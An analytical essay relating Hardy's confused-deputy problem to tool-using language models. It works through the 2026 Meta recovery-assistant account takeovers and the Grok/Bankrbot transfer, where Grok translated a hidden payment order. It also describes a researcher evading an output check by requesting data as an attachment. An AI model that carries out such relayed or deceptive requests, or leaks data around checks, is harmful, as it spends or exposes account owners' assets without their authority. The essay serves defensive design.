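# Language models as confused deputies and decryption oracles inside larger systems

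## The compiler that overwrote a billing file, and why language models invite the same error

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to do something for a requester who had no permission to do it. A component's authority is whatever it can read, change or spend, no matter who asks. Security engineers call the person, organisation or program behind a request its principal. A confused deputy acts on its own permissions when the principal's permissions should determine what happens.

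Cryptography has a related idea, the oracle, which is a component whose answers to chosen queries reveal information about a secret it holds. A decryption oracle reveals the content of protected data, whole or piece by piece, to someone without the key. Some web servers acted as decryption oracles because their error messages revealed whether a decrypted message had correct padding.

Both ideas are older than language models, which are programs that learn from large bodies of text and write replies to the text they receive. The ideas apply to language models because companies now use the models for more than conversation. A model may be able to search a firm's mail, query its customer database, issue a refund or pay from an account. Often, some of the people who can give the model text to read aren't allowed to do any of these things themselves.

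### A compiler with two sources of authority

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a three-page paper published in October 1988. Hardy, by then at Key Logic, called it a "nearly true story" about events that took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare kept its compiler, which translated source code into a form the machine could run, in a system directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also counted which features of the programming language people used and wrote the counts to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, Tymshare's engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its home directory. That directory also contained the billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL.

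A user learned the name (SYSX)BILL and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in SYSX, found the license and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Nothing malfunctioned, because the operating system checked the compiler's permissions and the compiler was allowed to write to the file. Hardy then went through the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse any file outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmer wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to the directory might want output there. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held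 other sensitive files, and every new one would require another change to the compiler.

The code that wrote the debugging file was correct when it was written, but became wrong later, when someone granted the compiler the license so that it could record statistics. To notice this in advance, the engineers would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy added that even then it was not clear what they should have changed.

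Hardy traced the error to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who started it and the license. The compiler was supposed to write the statistics under the license and the debugging output under the user's authority, but a request to open a file contained only the file's name. The compiler could not specify which authority it was using, and the operating system opened the file if either one was enough.

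Tymshare patched the system with a new call that let a program "switch hats", or select one of its two authorities before asking for a file. If the program selected the user's authority, its request for (SYSX)BILL failed, as it should. The patch did not generalise well, because some applications soon needed more than two authorities and separate mechanisms handled authority over things other than files. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had become so complicated that the last version Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

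### Naming a file and having permission to use it

Systems that keep permissions in access lists share Tymshare's problem. An access list belongs to a resource and records who may do what with it. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro start from the usual textbook table, with programs or users down the side and resources across the top. For Hardy's story, it would look like this.

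| | (SYSX)STAT | (SYSX)BILL | The user's own file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler, by its license | write | write | no access |
| User | no access | no access | write |

An access list is one column of this table, stored with the file, and a capability list is one row, stored with the program. Since both kinds of list record the same entries, many computer scientists concluded that the two were equivalent. Miller and colleagues call this a myth, because the table leaves out how a running program refers to a resource. Under access lists, a program refers to a file by a name from a shared set of names. The name carries no permission, so the system looks up the requesting program's identity in the file's list. The name and the permission can therefore come from different parties, as in Hardy's story, where the user supplied the name and the compiler supplied the permission.

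They use "ambient authority" to mean authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that has no key and opens by itself for anyone allowed through. File permissions in Unix work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting any credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

In access control, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants access to it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler would hold a capability to the statistics file from the start, and a user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability to the output file. The user could not send the output to the billing file, because they would have no capability to it and the compiler would never look up a file name under its own authority. The compiler would therefore not need a list of forbidden files or have to judge the user's rights.

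The security researcher Alan Karp's definition is "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." In Miller's March 2026 mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, Karp wrote that many of the people he works with on the safety of AI agents misread Hardy's story as a bug in the deputy or a failure to clean up the input. Others believe the fix is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Karp replied that least privilege solves other problems. Restricting the compiler's license to (SYSX)STAT would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics, which the compiler needed to be able to write.

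That definition fits the compiler well, though it covers only part of the problem. In 2016, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believed to be the first formal account of when a program is free of such attacks, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. A program is safe if, for every location an attacker would like to change, either the attacker's choices make no difference to what ends up there or the attacker could have written the same value there directly. By this standard, capabilities stop the attack on the compiler, but not an attack in which the deputy already holds the right reference and the attacker only influences what the deputy writes to it. The example is a web server that copies a visitor's text into a database the visitor cannot write to. The visitor names no resource, so there is no missing capability to reveal the attack.

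Rajani and colleagues instead track provenance. Their system labels each value by the least trusted source that influenced it and refuses to write a value with a low label to a protected location. A simpler version tracks only direct copying, so it misses cases where an attacker's value decides which of two branches a program takes. The full version tracks those too, and they prove that it prevents every confused deputy attack in the small programming language they model. The difference between naming a resource and influencing a value matters a good deal for language models, because an attacker who cannot choose which bank account a payment comes from may still influence where it goes.

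### The language model as a component

A language model by itself only turns text into text. Its context window is all the text it receives at one time: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, documents that other software has retrieved, and the results of earlier actions. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests, such as a database query or a payment, that the model writes and other software carries out. A model that works through a task by making one tool call after another is an agent.

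*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model uses tools. The model receives definitions of the available tools and writes a call that names one of them and fills in its values. A host program executes the call and returns the result to the context window, where it can affect the next call. Services such as a database or a bank require credentials, which are passwords or access keys. The user who asked for the task, the model that picked the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may be four different entities, in which case a valid credential gives the service very little information about who wanted the action. Tool use is widespread. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories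 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

The model generates the values in a tool call. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes this because developers used to ordinary programs tend to overlook it. The model samples the values from a probability distribution that depends on everything in the context window, including whatever the agent has retrieved. The user did not type them, and no fixed rule derives them from the user's identity.

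The model receives all of this as a single stream of text. A developer can mark where a retrieved document begins and ends, and can add a rule telling the model to ignore any instructions inside it. But that rule is also text in the same window, so the model may follow the document's instructions instead. Training can make a model favour the developer's rule, but it does not give the developer a separate channel for instructions.

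Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its principal. It usually arrives in emails, web pages and shared documents. Surapani and colleagues observe that an agent needs permission to read an inbox, and that strangers can leave instructions there. They consider prompt injection a variety of the confused deputy, in which the agent uses the user's authority to follow instructions in untrusted content.

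Some instructions in outside text are legitimate. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe from a website. If the recipe calls for baking at 350°F, the agent should do so. The paper therefore counts an action as indirect prompt injection only if the instruction behind it came from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's task. It reserves the term "direct prompt injection" for a user's attempts to override the developer's instructions, for instance by asking a customer service agent to disregard its rules and explain a confidential pricing method. A filter that checks only the wording cannot tell legitimate instructions from attacks, because the same sentence may be either, depending on the context.

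### A confused deputy that nobody has tricked

Siu and colleagues also give a formal definition of the confused deputy for agents. Let R be the set of permissions in a system, written as pairs of a party and a resource. A user has logged in and started a task, and in the course of it the agent takes an action that accesses some target. The agent is a confused deputy if

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

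In words, the user may not access the target, the agent may, and the agent does so for the user.

Their example is an employee who types "show me all employee salaries" to a company assistant. The employee has no access to the human resources database, but the assistant does because it also performs administrative tasks. If it runs the query and prints the answer, it meets the definition of a confused deputy. A prompt injection detector would find nothing, because the request involves no hostile document or hidden instruction. The employee may even have asked in good faith. In experiments by Baig and colleagues, agents likewise handed over another customer's records after receiving an ordinary business request for a comparison.

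*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) gives nearly the same definition but makes the causal link a separate condition: the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy performs the forbidden operation as a consequence. This condition rules out coincidence. If an assistant reads the salary table at midnight to prepare the payroll, an employee's greeting five minutes earlier does not make it a confused deputy.

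Taken literally, the definition is too broad, because many deputies exist to do, within limits, what their users cannot do alone. Hardy's compiler was supposed to write usage statistics to a file that no ordinary user could touch. An assistant might properly tell a manager the average salary in a department without revealing any individual salary. Rajani and colleagues encountered this problem in their version of the compiler example, where the size of the program a user submits legitimately affects the billing file. They let a programmer mark code as endorsed, meaning that it is meant to act on the requester's behalf, and they exclude endorsed code from the definition, though someone still has to decide which code to endorse.

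A simple rule that follows from the definition is to give an agent only the permissions that everyone in the chain of requests has, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes. The rule would have stopped the salary query. It would also have stopped Hardy's compiler from recording its statistics, since the user who started it had no right to write to the statistics file, and Hardy warned anyone looking for a solution not to forget that file. Gallo's model is less restrictive, because a user's permissions can include operations the user is entitled to cause as well as those the user may perform directly. The manager could then have permission to obtain departmental averages but not to read the table.

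### Where the comparison with the compiler breaks down

Hardy's compiler was an ordinary program that always did the same thing with the same input. It used its two sources of authority in separate routines, one for writing statistics and the other for writing debugging output. Once Tymshare had added the call for switching hats, an engineer could insert it in each routine to select the right authority. The repair was clumsy, but an engineer could check it by reading the code.

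A language model has no such places. Whether it queries the salary table or the holiday calendar depends on a computation over the whole context window, much of which other people may have written. A developer could add a field to every tool call to identify whose authority is being used. But the model would fill in that field from the same text that produced the rest of the call, so anyone who could influence the choice of resource could also try to influence the declared authority.

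Baig and colleagues call a component of this kind a stochastic deputy and define it by three conditions. First, it has authority over more resources than the current request needs, and it chooses which authority to use. Second, the process behind that choice is not guaranteed to be correct, so identical inputs may lead to different uses of authority, and there is no proof that the choice matches what the requester is entitled to. Third, it receives instructions and data through a single channel, so anyone who can place text where it reads can give it instructions that compete with the principal's.

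Hardy's compiler met only the first of these conditions. Baig and colleagues conclude from the shared channel that the classical remedy fails. Earlier defences, as they describe them, either pass the deputy an unforgeable reference or teach it to check whose authority it is using, and both assume the deputy can reliably tell instructions from data. Testing cannot replace these defences, because there is no guarantee of how the model will behave. A thousand successful trials show that failures are probably rare, but not that they are impossible. On this view, an argument that the system is secure cannot rest on the model's good behaviour.

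The shared channel seems to account for most of the vulnerability, and randomness for less of it than the name suggests. Even if an operator ran a model so that the same input always gave the same output, an attacker who controls part of the input could supply a different input.

The conclusion about the classical remedy is right for checks that the deputy has to perform, but as stated it goes too far for capabilities, because in Hardy's version the compiler doesn't have to reason about anyone's rights. It writes to whatever reference the user hands over, and the user cannot hand over a reference to the billing file. Baig and colleagues in effect grant this later in the same paper. Their solution removes the customer's identifier from the tool's parameters so that the model cannot name another customer, and they write that the capability response "maps precisely" onto it.

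But a design fails if it gives a model several capabilities at once and relies on the model to use each for its proper purpose. Miller and colleagues had already described a version of this problem in ordinary programs. They compare a capability to a key, and a program that tries every key on its ring until one opens the door can be confused even though its keys are distinct. To be safe, the program must keep a record of what each key is for. An engineer can write a program that does this, but with a language model, the record would be more text in the context window.

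A second reason to keep capabilities out of the context window is that the model could leak them. Most capability systems separate capabilities from data, so a program with permission to send data cannot use it to send a capability. Miller and colleagues point out that when a capability is just a string of characters, it can go anywhere data can. Everything a model reads is a string of characters, so an access token in the context window could reappear in an email or web address that the model writes, and the recipient might then be able to use it.

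Several papers from late 2026 propose that software outside the model hold the capabilities and issue them. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) treats each tool call the model proposes as an untrusted request. A policy engine, an ordinary program that follows written rules, checks whether this agent may take this action in this session, and if so issues a signed capability for it. A gateway in front of the tool verifies the capability before passing the call on. In the paper's sample policy for a banking agent, a capability to send money lasts thirty seconds and covers one payment. Capabilities still work when a model takes the compiler's place, in the sense that a successful injection can change what the model proposes but not the rules the engine applies.

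A capability for one payment does not determine who receives the money. Rajani and colleagues had found this gap, in which the attacker names no forbidden resource and influences only a value, and Suresh and Gao close it in a similar way. The policy marks certain arguments, such as the payee, as sensitive. The software records which sources supplied which values during the task and rejects a payee whose name appears only in untrusted text. It accepts a payee whom the user has also named. However, if the policy's author has marked an untrustworthy source as trusted, the software will approve the payment.

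*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that pass parts of a task to other agents. In its leading example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the first agent asks a second one to format it. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send the text to an outside address. The second agent's capability lets it transform the text and return it to the user, but not send it to that address. The agent can pass on a narrower capability but not a wider one, and if the user cancels the task, every capability derived from it stops working. Two freely available models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 test cases. The monitor blocked all of those proposals, so the protection depended almost entirely on the monitor rather than the models' judgement.

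The cancellation rule addresses a concern that Gallo raises about long chains of requests. A capability prevents confusion at the step where a requester hands it over. If a program keeps the capability and later uses it while serving somebody else, the permission is no longer tied to the request, and the program is again acting on whatever permissions it holds. Both systems therefore tie a capability to more than its holder. Suresh and Gao bind it to one session and one declared purpose, and Tran-Truong and colleagues bind it to an unbroken line of grants that starts with the user.

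Neither binding prevents a leak to a destination that is both authorized and visible to outsiders. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot prevent such a leak if it ignores both the content and the quantity of what passes through it. For example, an agent that reviews code needs permission to post comments in the repository. If outsiders can read the comments, the agent can disclose an unpublished security flaw in one of them while staying within its purpose, its permitted operations and its list of destinations. To stop that, something has to examine the comment before it is posted, and capabilities alone do not do so.

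## Meta's account recovery assistant, 2026

The assistant that shows one employee everyone's salaries is invented, but a real case of the same kind came to light at the end of May 2026, when strangers took over Instagram accounts by asking an AI support assistant for access. The assistant belonged to Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook. The attackers made their request directly, without hiding instructions in a document or web page, and Meta's system carried it out with authority that they lacked.

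### What the assistant was for

Meta conceded in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that its support "hasn't always met expectations" and announced that it was testing an AI assistant on Facebook. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, quotes a blog called The CyberSec Guru as saying that recovering a valuable Instagram account could previously take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system.

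Meta began releasing the assistant worldwide on 19 March 2026. Meta (2026) promised to resolve account problems "from start to finish", and the assistant could carry out some requests itself, such as resetting a password or updating a profile. At launch these actions were available on Facebook and planned for Instagram. Meta had also begun to offer the assistant to people who could not log in to either service, at first in selected cases in the United States and Canada. Meta's *Customer support*, an undated product page, lists changing a user's contact information among the assistant's functions.

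Whoever controls an account's email address can normally reset its password, so a component that can change the address effectively has authority over the whole account. The assistant had this authority while talking to people who could not log in and so had not yet shown that the account was theirs.

### From a new address to a new password

Videos of the method circulated on Telegram and X. Bruce Schneier's *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026) quotes a news account of one posted on X. In the video, a user asked the assistant to add a new email address to a named account. The assistant sent a verification code to the new address. The user typed the code into the chat, got a button for resetting the password and chose a new one. TechCrunch confirmed that the code had arrived in the mailbox shown in the video, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's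 own AI chatbot*.

The code showed that the requester could read mail at the new address, but not that they owned the account, because that address had never been linked to it. A code sent to the address already on the account would have gone to the owner, and the attempt would have failed.

Meta gave its own explanation in a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska on 5 June, *Incident Notification* (2026). It says the tool, called High Touch Support, lets users request a password reset link by email. Separate code should have rejected any request whose email address did not match the one on the account, but a bug caused it to send the link to the new address. The letter describes a link, while the video shows a code and a button, but in both cases the new address was not checked against the one on the account.

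Meta also wrote that the tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". That may be true of the assistant if its job was only to pass requests along, but Meta's engineers had connected it to a recovery path with no working check on the requester. In Hardy's compiler story, the operating system checked permissions, but the wrong party's. At Instagram, the check on the requester's claim failed, and the recovery system had enough authority of its own to complete the reset.

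### The takeovers and the repair

*Data Breach Notices* (Office of the Maine Attorney General, 2026) dates Meta's breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, just over six weeks later. The breach may have started earlier. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Telegram messages reviewed by 404 Media suggested the flaw had existed for months. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that The CyberSec Guru found the first mention of the method in late March. That would be within two weeks of the assistant's release, although a mention on Telegram does not prove that anyone had yet taken over an account.

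The best-known takeovers happened on the last weekend of May. Attackers posted pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House account, which had been inactive since 2017, and on the account of John Bentivegna, Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The cosmetics retailer Sephora and Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, also lost control of their accounts. Other attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The Decoder reports that two of the stolen names had a combined market value of more than $1 million.

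On Monday, 1 June, Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone announced that the company had resolved the issue and was securing the affected accounts. He also called a claim about world leaders "totally false", in a post reproduced in ProPakistani's *Major AI Chatbot Security Flaw Let Hackers Take Over Instagram Accounts* (2026). More users reported losing their accounts on Tuesday, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* includes hackers' claim that Meta had removed only a button from the app and that the path behind it still worked.

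Meta's account contradicts Tuesday's reports of attacks. In its letter, Meta says it disabled the tool on 31 May, the day it discovered the exploitation, which took the faulty code out of service, and that it cancelled every outstanding reset link the code had produced. The Decoder dates an emergency fix two days earlier, to the evening of 29 May. Tuesday's reports are hard to interpret because Meta was by then securing accounts itself, and Stone had warned that some users would receive reset notices or security questions. Some users may have mistaken these measures for an attack.

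Meta required the owners of all potentially affected accounts to authenticate again and told them to reset their passwords. It promised to fix the comparison of addresses before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

### Two-factor authentication and the number of accounts

Two-factor authentication requires a password and a second proof at login, usually a code from the owner's phone. Reports disagree on whether it stopped the takeovers.

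| Source | Did it stop them? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | The company's description of the flaw in its letter |
| Krebs on Security | Yes | The hackers who released the video said the method failed on such accounts |
| Android Authority | No | Wong said that a second account of hers was taken with the protection on |
| The Decoder | No | A general statement that attackers bypassed it |
| Tangermann | No | A statement that changing the email address let attackers complete it |

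The first answer is more likely for the flaw that Meta described. Meta and the hackers agree on this limit, although Meta had a reason to play down the damage and the hackers had a reason to exaggerate it. Tangermann's explanation seems to confuse two codes. The assistant sent one to the new email address during recovery, but Meta describes the second factor at login as a code from the user's phone or an authenticator app, which an attacker could not get through a new email address.

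Wong's report is harder to dismiss because it comes from a security researcher and concerns a particular account, but it does not establish how the attacker got in. The Decoder mentions a second method, then circulating on Telegram, that went through Facebook's recovery process, and the attacker may have used that instead.

This disagreement affects the number of victims. Maine's listing gives a total of 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. In the Nebraska letter, which covers 37 users in that state, Meta says it counted users whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who did not have two-factor authentication on, and whose accounts an unauthorized person had probably entered. Meta calls the total an "upper bound" because some of those people may have been owners recovering their own accounts. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, broke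 the news of the filing but reported "at least" 20,225, treating Meta's upper bound as a lower bound.

It is an upper bound only on the size of the group Meta defined. That group would exclude an account like Wong's, which was taken over while two-factor authentication was on. It would also exclude an account whose password an attacker changed without managing to log in, even though the owner had to recover it.

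The listing does not specify whether the total is for the United States or the world. Maine and Nebraska together have about 3.4 million people and 67 of the cases. At that rate, the United States would have fewer than 7,000 cases, so the total probably includes other countries, though two small states are weak evidence.

### Why this was not prompt injection

Several experts described the attack to Reuters as prompt injection, in a report that Inside Retail republished as *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness*. The Decoder calls it both a prompt injection and a confused deputy attack, arguing that a language model cannot reliably distinguish a harmless request from a malicious instruction. Willison (2026), who coined the term "prompt injection", thought the incident hardly qualified.

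Willison is right. The user sent the text as a chat message, and the model treated it as a user's request. The user lied about who they were, but the model did not mistake a document for an instruction.

The attack does not fit the narrower category of direct prompt injection either, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. The assistant existed to help people who had lost access to their accounts, and the attackers asked for that help. If Meta had instructed the assistant to refuse unfamiliar addresses, persuading it to accept one would count as direct injection. But Meta's statement that the tool functioned as intended suggests there was no such rule.

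The incident meets Siu and colleagues' definition of a confused deputy. The requester had no permission to change the account, but the recovery system did, and it made the change for them. As with the salary query, a filter for hostile instructions would have found nothing. Tracking where values come from would not have helped much either. The banking policy that Suresh and Gao propose accepts a payee the user has named. Here the attacker was the user, so a similar rule for email addresses would have accepted the attacker's address.

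Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift gave Reuters a more accurate diagnosis: "The model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls."

### A human agent with the same powers

A human support agent could have made the same mistake. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers already trick support staff into granting access to other people's accounts. If the agent's software will send a reset link to any address the agent types, only the agent's caution protects the account.

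That caution still has some value, because a person might wonder why someone wanted to add a new email address to a former president's White House account after nine years of inactivity, and might ask a colleague before doing it.

It is unclear how much of this judgement Instagram's older process contained. Meta's December 2025 description of account recovery lists recognised devices, familiar locations and an optional selfie video, but not what a human reviewer would look for. The CyberSec Guru describes automated tickets for ordinary cases and a manual review lasting days for disputed ones. The informal protection was therefore probably a reviewer's sense that a request looked odd, along with the delay, which gave the real owner time to notice and object.

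The assistant removed both. It typically answered in under five seconds at any hour. If Meta's upper bound is close to the true figure, attackers took an average of about 450 accounts a day. Victims told 404 Media, for *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, that they could not take their problem to a human.

### Where the check belongs

The recovery service has to check proof of ownership against contact details already on file, regardless of what the assistant concludes. A confident or sympathetic conversation should not change the result.

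"Already on file" has to mean on file before the conversation began. If the assistant can add an address first, and the service then checks the reset request against the updated record, the addresses will match and the attacker will get in. Adding an address therefore needs the same proof as resetting the password. So does changing the two-factor settings, since Meta's product page lists two-factor setup among the assistant's functions.

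A reader commenting on Schneier's post proposed a second limit, keeping the reset tokens away from the assistant. The service would send the token directly to the owner, so the assistant could not pass it to anyone else even if the first check failed.

Schneier is less hopeful about such assistants. He expects attackers to find many other tactics, which Meta cannot block as a class, and concludes that chatbots built on language models "are not trustworthy enough for this application". This is a sound objection to letting an assistant decide who owns an account, but it is much weaker if the service decides, because an attacker who deceives the assistant could then do little more than trigger an unexpected email to the owner. Under Meta's promised fix, the service makes this decision by comparing the address with existing account information before any reset begins.

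The rule disadvantages people who have lost both their password and their old mailbox, who are among those who most need a recovery service. Some of them will have another detail on file. The Decoder suggests notifying a device that the owner has already verified, and a phone number could also work if it was on the account beforehand. Meta would have to use the slower manual review for owners with none of these left.

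## The Grok and Bankrbot transfer of May 2026

On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot moved 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB out of a wallet assigned to Grok, xAI's chatbot, after Grok published a payment order that someone else had written. Bankrbot correctly identified the account behind the request, a check that Meta's recovery system failed to make four weeks later, but it still paid a stranger.

### How a chatbot came to have a wallet

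Grok has an account on the social network X and replies publicly to users who tag it in a post. Bankrbot is also on X and belongs to Bankr, a company that lets people manage cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences. A user can tag Bankrbot and ask it to send tokens (units of a cryptocurrency), exchange them for others, or create a new kind.

Users had combined the two bots before. According to the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, someone asked Grok in March 2025 to name a new token. Grok suggested DRB, and the user launched it through Bankr. Within three days the token had a total market value of $38 million, and people launched more than 16 others in the same way.

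An owner of cryptocurrency normally signs each payment with a private key, a secret that nobody else should have. Bankr's users don't have to do this. Privy, which supplies Bankr's wallets, explains that users get a wallet tied to their X account when they first contact Bankrbot. After that, they can make a payment just by posting from the account. X has checked the author's login, Bankrbot interprets the post, and the system signs the transaction. Bankr made no exception for Grok, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes the company's explanation that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet".

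This works fairly well for people, who rarely post a payment order they don't mean. Grok's account is different because it exists to answer users of X, so any of them can influence what it posts, even though xAI controls the login. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said that no one at xAI administered the wallet and that it could be controlled only through Grok's account.

The wallet's authority was ambient in Miller and colleagues' sense. An order to Bankrbot had to name an amount and a recipient, but not the wallet that would pay, because Bankrbot inferred the wallet from the account that posted the order. Any post by Grok therefore carried the wallet's authority, whatever the post was about.

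### From a coded message to a payment

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives the fullest account. The attacker posted a message containing Morse code and tagged Grok. Grok replied with a plain English translation, which tagged Bankrbot and contained an instruction to send the tokens. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and quickly sold them, and the attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes.

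The transfer certainly happened, because it is recorded on the public ledger of Base, the network that carries the token. CryptoSlate valued it at roughly $155,000 to $200,000, and John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* gave a figure within that range. Bankr confirmed that an instruction from Grok had triggered the payment.

The evidence for the Morse code is weaker. It comes from posts on X, and the attacker deleted the original message before CryptoSlate could examine it. John wrote that nobody had recovered the text and mentioned Morse code only as a technique known from similar attacks. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* add no witnesses. The first qualifies nearly every step with "reportedly" and lists one news article as its source, and the second's summary is labeled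 as AI-generated.

Reports also describe a preparatory step involving a Bankr Club membership token, which was an NFT (a unique digital token). BeInCrypto and John write that the attacker gave the token to Grok's wallet and that it enabled the wallet to make transfers. John attributes this to a user on X. CryptoSlate writes that the attacker found the token in the wallet, and says only that it reportedly widened the wallet's privileges.

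Bankr's help pages do not settle the matter. An undated page describes the original Club tokens as souvenirs that do not confer membership, but that may not have been true in May. Bankless's list of membership benefits included lower fees, unlimited requests and faster responses on X, but not transfers. The help page also says that using Bankr at all requires a subscription or prepaid credit. If a similar rule applied in May and the token still conferred membership, the gift may simply have made Grok's account a paying member.

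If the gift did widen the wallet's permissions, Bankr had a second flaw. Anyone can send a token to a public wallet without the owner's agreement, so a stranger could then have widened those permissions before misusing them.

0xDeployer said that 80 per cent of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20 per cent with DRB holders. Some reports described the missing part as an informal bug bounty, a reward for reporting a security flaw. A group called the DRB Task Force rejected that description, called the incident theft and said the attacker had offered to return the 80 per cent only after community members obtained his personal details. By either account, the recovery depended on finding and persuading the recipient, because nobody can reverse a transfer on Base once the network has recorded it.

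### Which component was the confused deputy

Bankr said in its statement that a prompt injection exploit "got grok to issue a transfer instruction", which makes the failure sound like Grok's. Under Siu and colleagues' definition, the confused deputy was Bankrbot, because it had permission to spend from the wallet and made a payment for an attacker who did not.

Bankrbot correctly identified the post as coming from Grok's account, but wrongly inferred that the account's owner had agreed to the payment. Authorship is good evidence of consent only if the author decides what to say. Grok was translating a payment order, so a faithful translation was also a payment order, even though Grok had not decided what it said.

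Accounts differ on what the attacker asked Grok to do, and so on how much Grok contributed. In CryptoSlate's account, the hidden text included the tag for Bankrbot, so Grok only had to translate it. According to the AI Incident Database's summary, the user also asked Grok to relay the message to Bankrbot. If so, Grok addressed a second system at a stranger's request, and xAI might reasonably want it to decline such requests. But Grok could have relayed the message without treating the payment as its own task, and none of the reports suggests that it meant to pay anyone.

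John instead describes Bankr's tools as part of Grok's own agent, so that Grok itself could move the money. Bankr's version is more likely, because its founder attributed the loss to a missing block on replies from Grok, and such a block would have been useless if Grok could call the wallet directly.

Formally, Grok was a confused deputy too. Its authority to post under its own name had become authority to spend, and it used that authority for someone who lacked it. But Bankr had attached the spending power to the account automatically, and people at Bankr were best placed to notice the change. Until then, translating a stranger's text had been harmless, just as Hardy's debugging code was correct until someone gave the compiler its license.

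The same distinction helps clarify the term "prompt injection", which Bankr and, according to John, Grok itself applied to the incident. Grok gave a user the translation they asked for, but the term fits what happened to Bankrbot, which followed an outsider's text as though its principal had given the order. Unusually, the text reached Bankrbot from the principal's own account.

### Why a filter on the coded message would have missed the fault

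If xAI had screened incoming posts for hidden instructions, the filter could have refused all Morse code, but an attacker could then have asked Grok to translate a sentence from another language, correct its spelling or repeat it. A better filter would have decoded the message and judged the result, but it would have found a request to send tokens to an address, the kind of request Bankr's customers normally make.

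The danger came from the combination of the sentence, the account that published it and a service that carried out financial transactions based on that account's posts. If the attacker had posted the sentence in plain English, Bankrbot would have looked for the tokens in the attacker's own wallet. Grok's translation would have been harmless if no payment bot had been reading its replies. A filter that examines only the incoming message cannot detect this combination.

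CryptoSlate proposes screening Grok's replies as well, to remove text that resembles a command to another program. This would probably have stopped the transfer, but xAI would need to know every service that acts on Grok's posts and what its commands look like, and would have to update the filter whenever a company launched a new service. Hardy's programmers had the same difficulty with their list of forbidden files.

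A more cautious model might also have refused. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the incident offline as one of 108 simulations of reported agent failures. They normally ran each model three times on a simulation, along with a control version without the reported cause, and used ordinary code to check for harm. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, repeated the Grok transfer, but none of the five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek did. They conclude that current models no longer make this mistake.

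That is encouraging, but they calculate that a clean result from so few runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 20 per cent. They also could not test the models on the original message, because it was gone. Most importantly, their result is about how models behave and does not change Bankr's rule. Even a very careful model might translate a sentence for a good reason, and Bankrbot would still have treated the translation as an order.

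The five models did worse in most of the other simulations with several agents. Seven of the nine simulations in that group reproduced the reported harm clearly enough to pass a statistical test. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna revealed account balances from a shared workspace in 20 of 30 runs, and in none of 60 control runs. Wang and colleagues also tried a check that scanned outgoing messages for balances, but they got around it by having the attacker request the balances as an attached file, which the check did not scan.

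### Bankr's safeguards before and after

0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok to prevent one language model from passing an injection to another. The block was missing after Bankr rewrote the agent. After the transfer, the company added a stronger block and directed owners to several optional controls, some of which restrict API keys, the credentials that other programs use to connect to Bankr.

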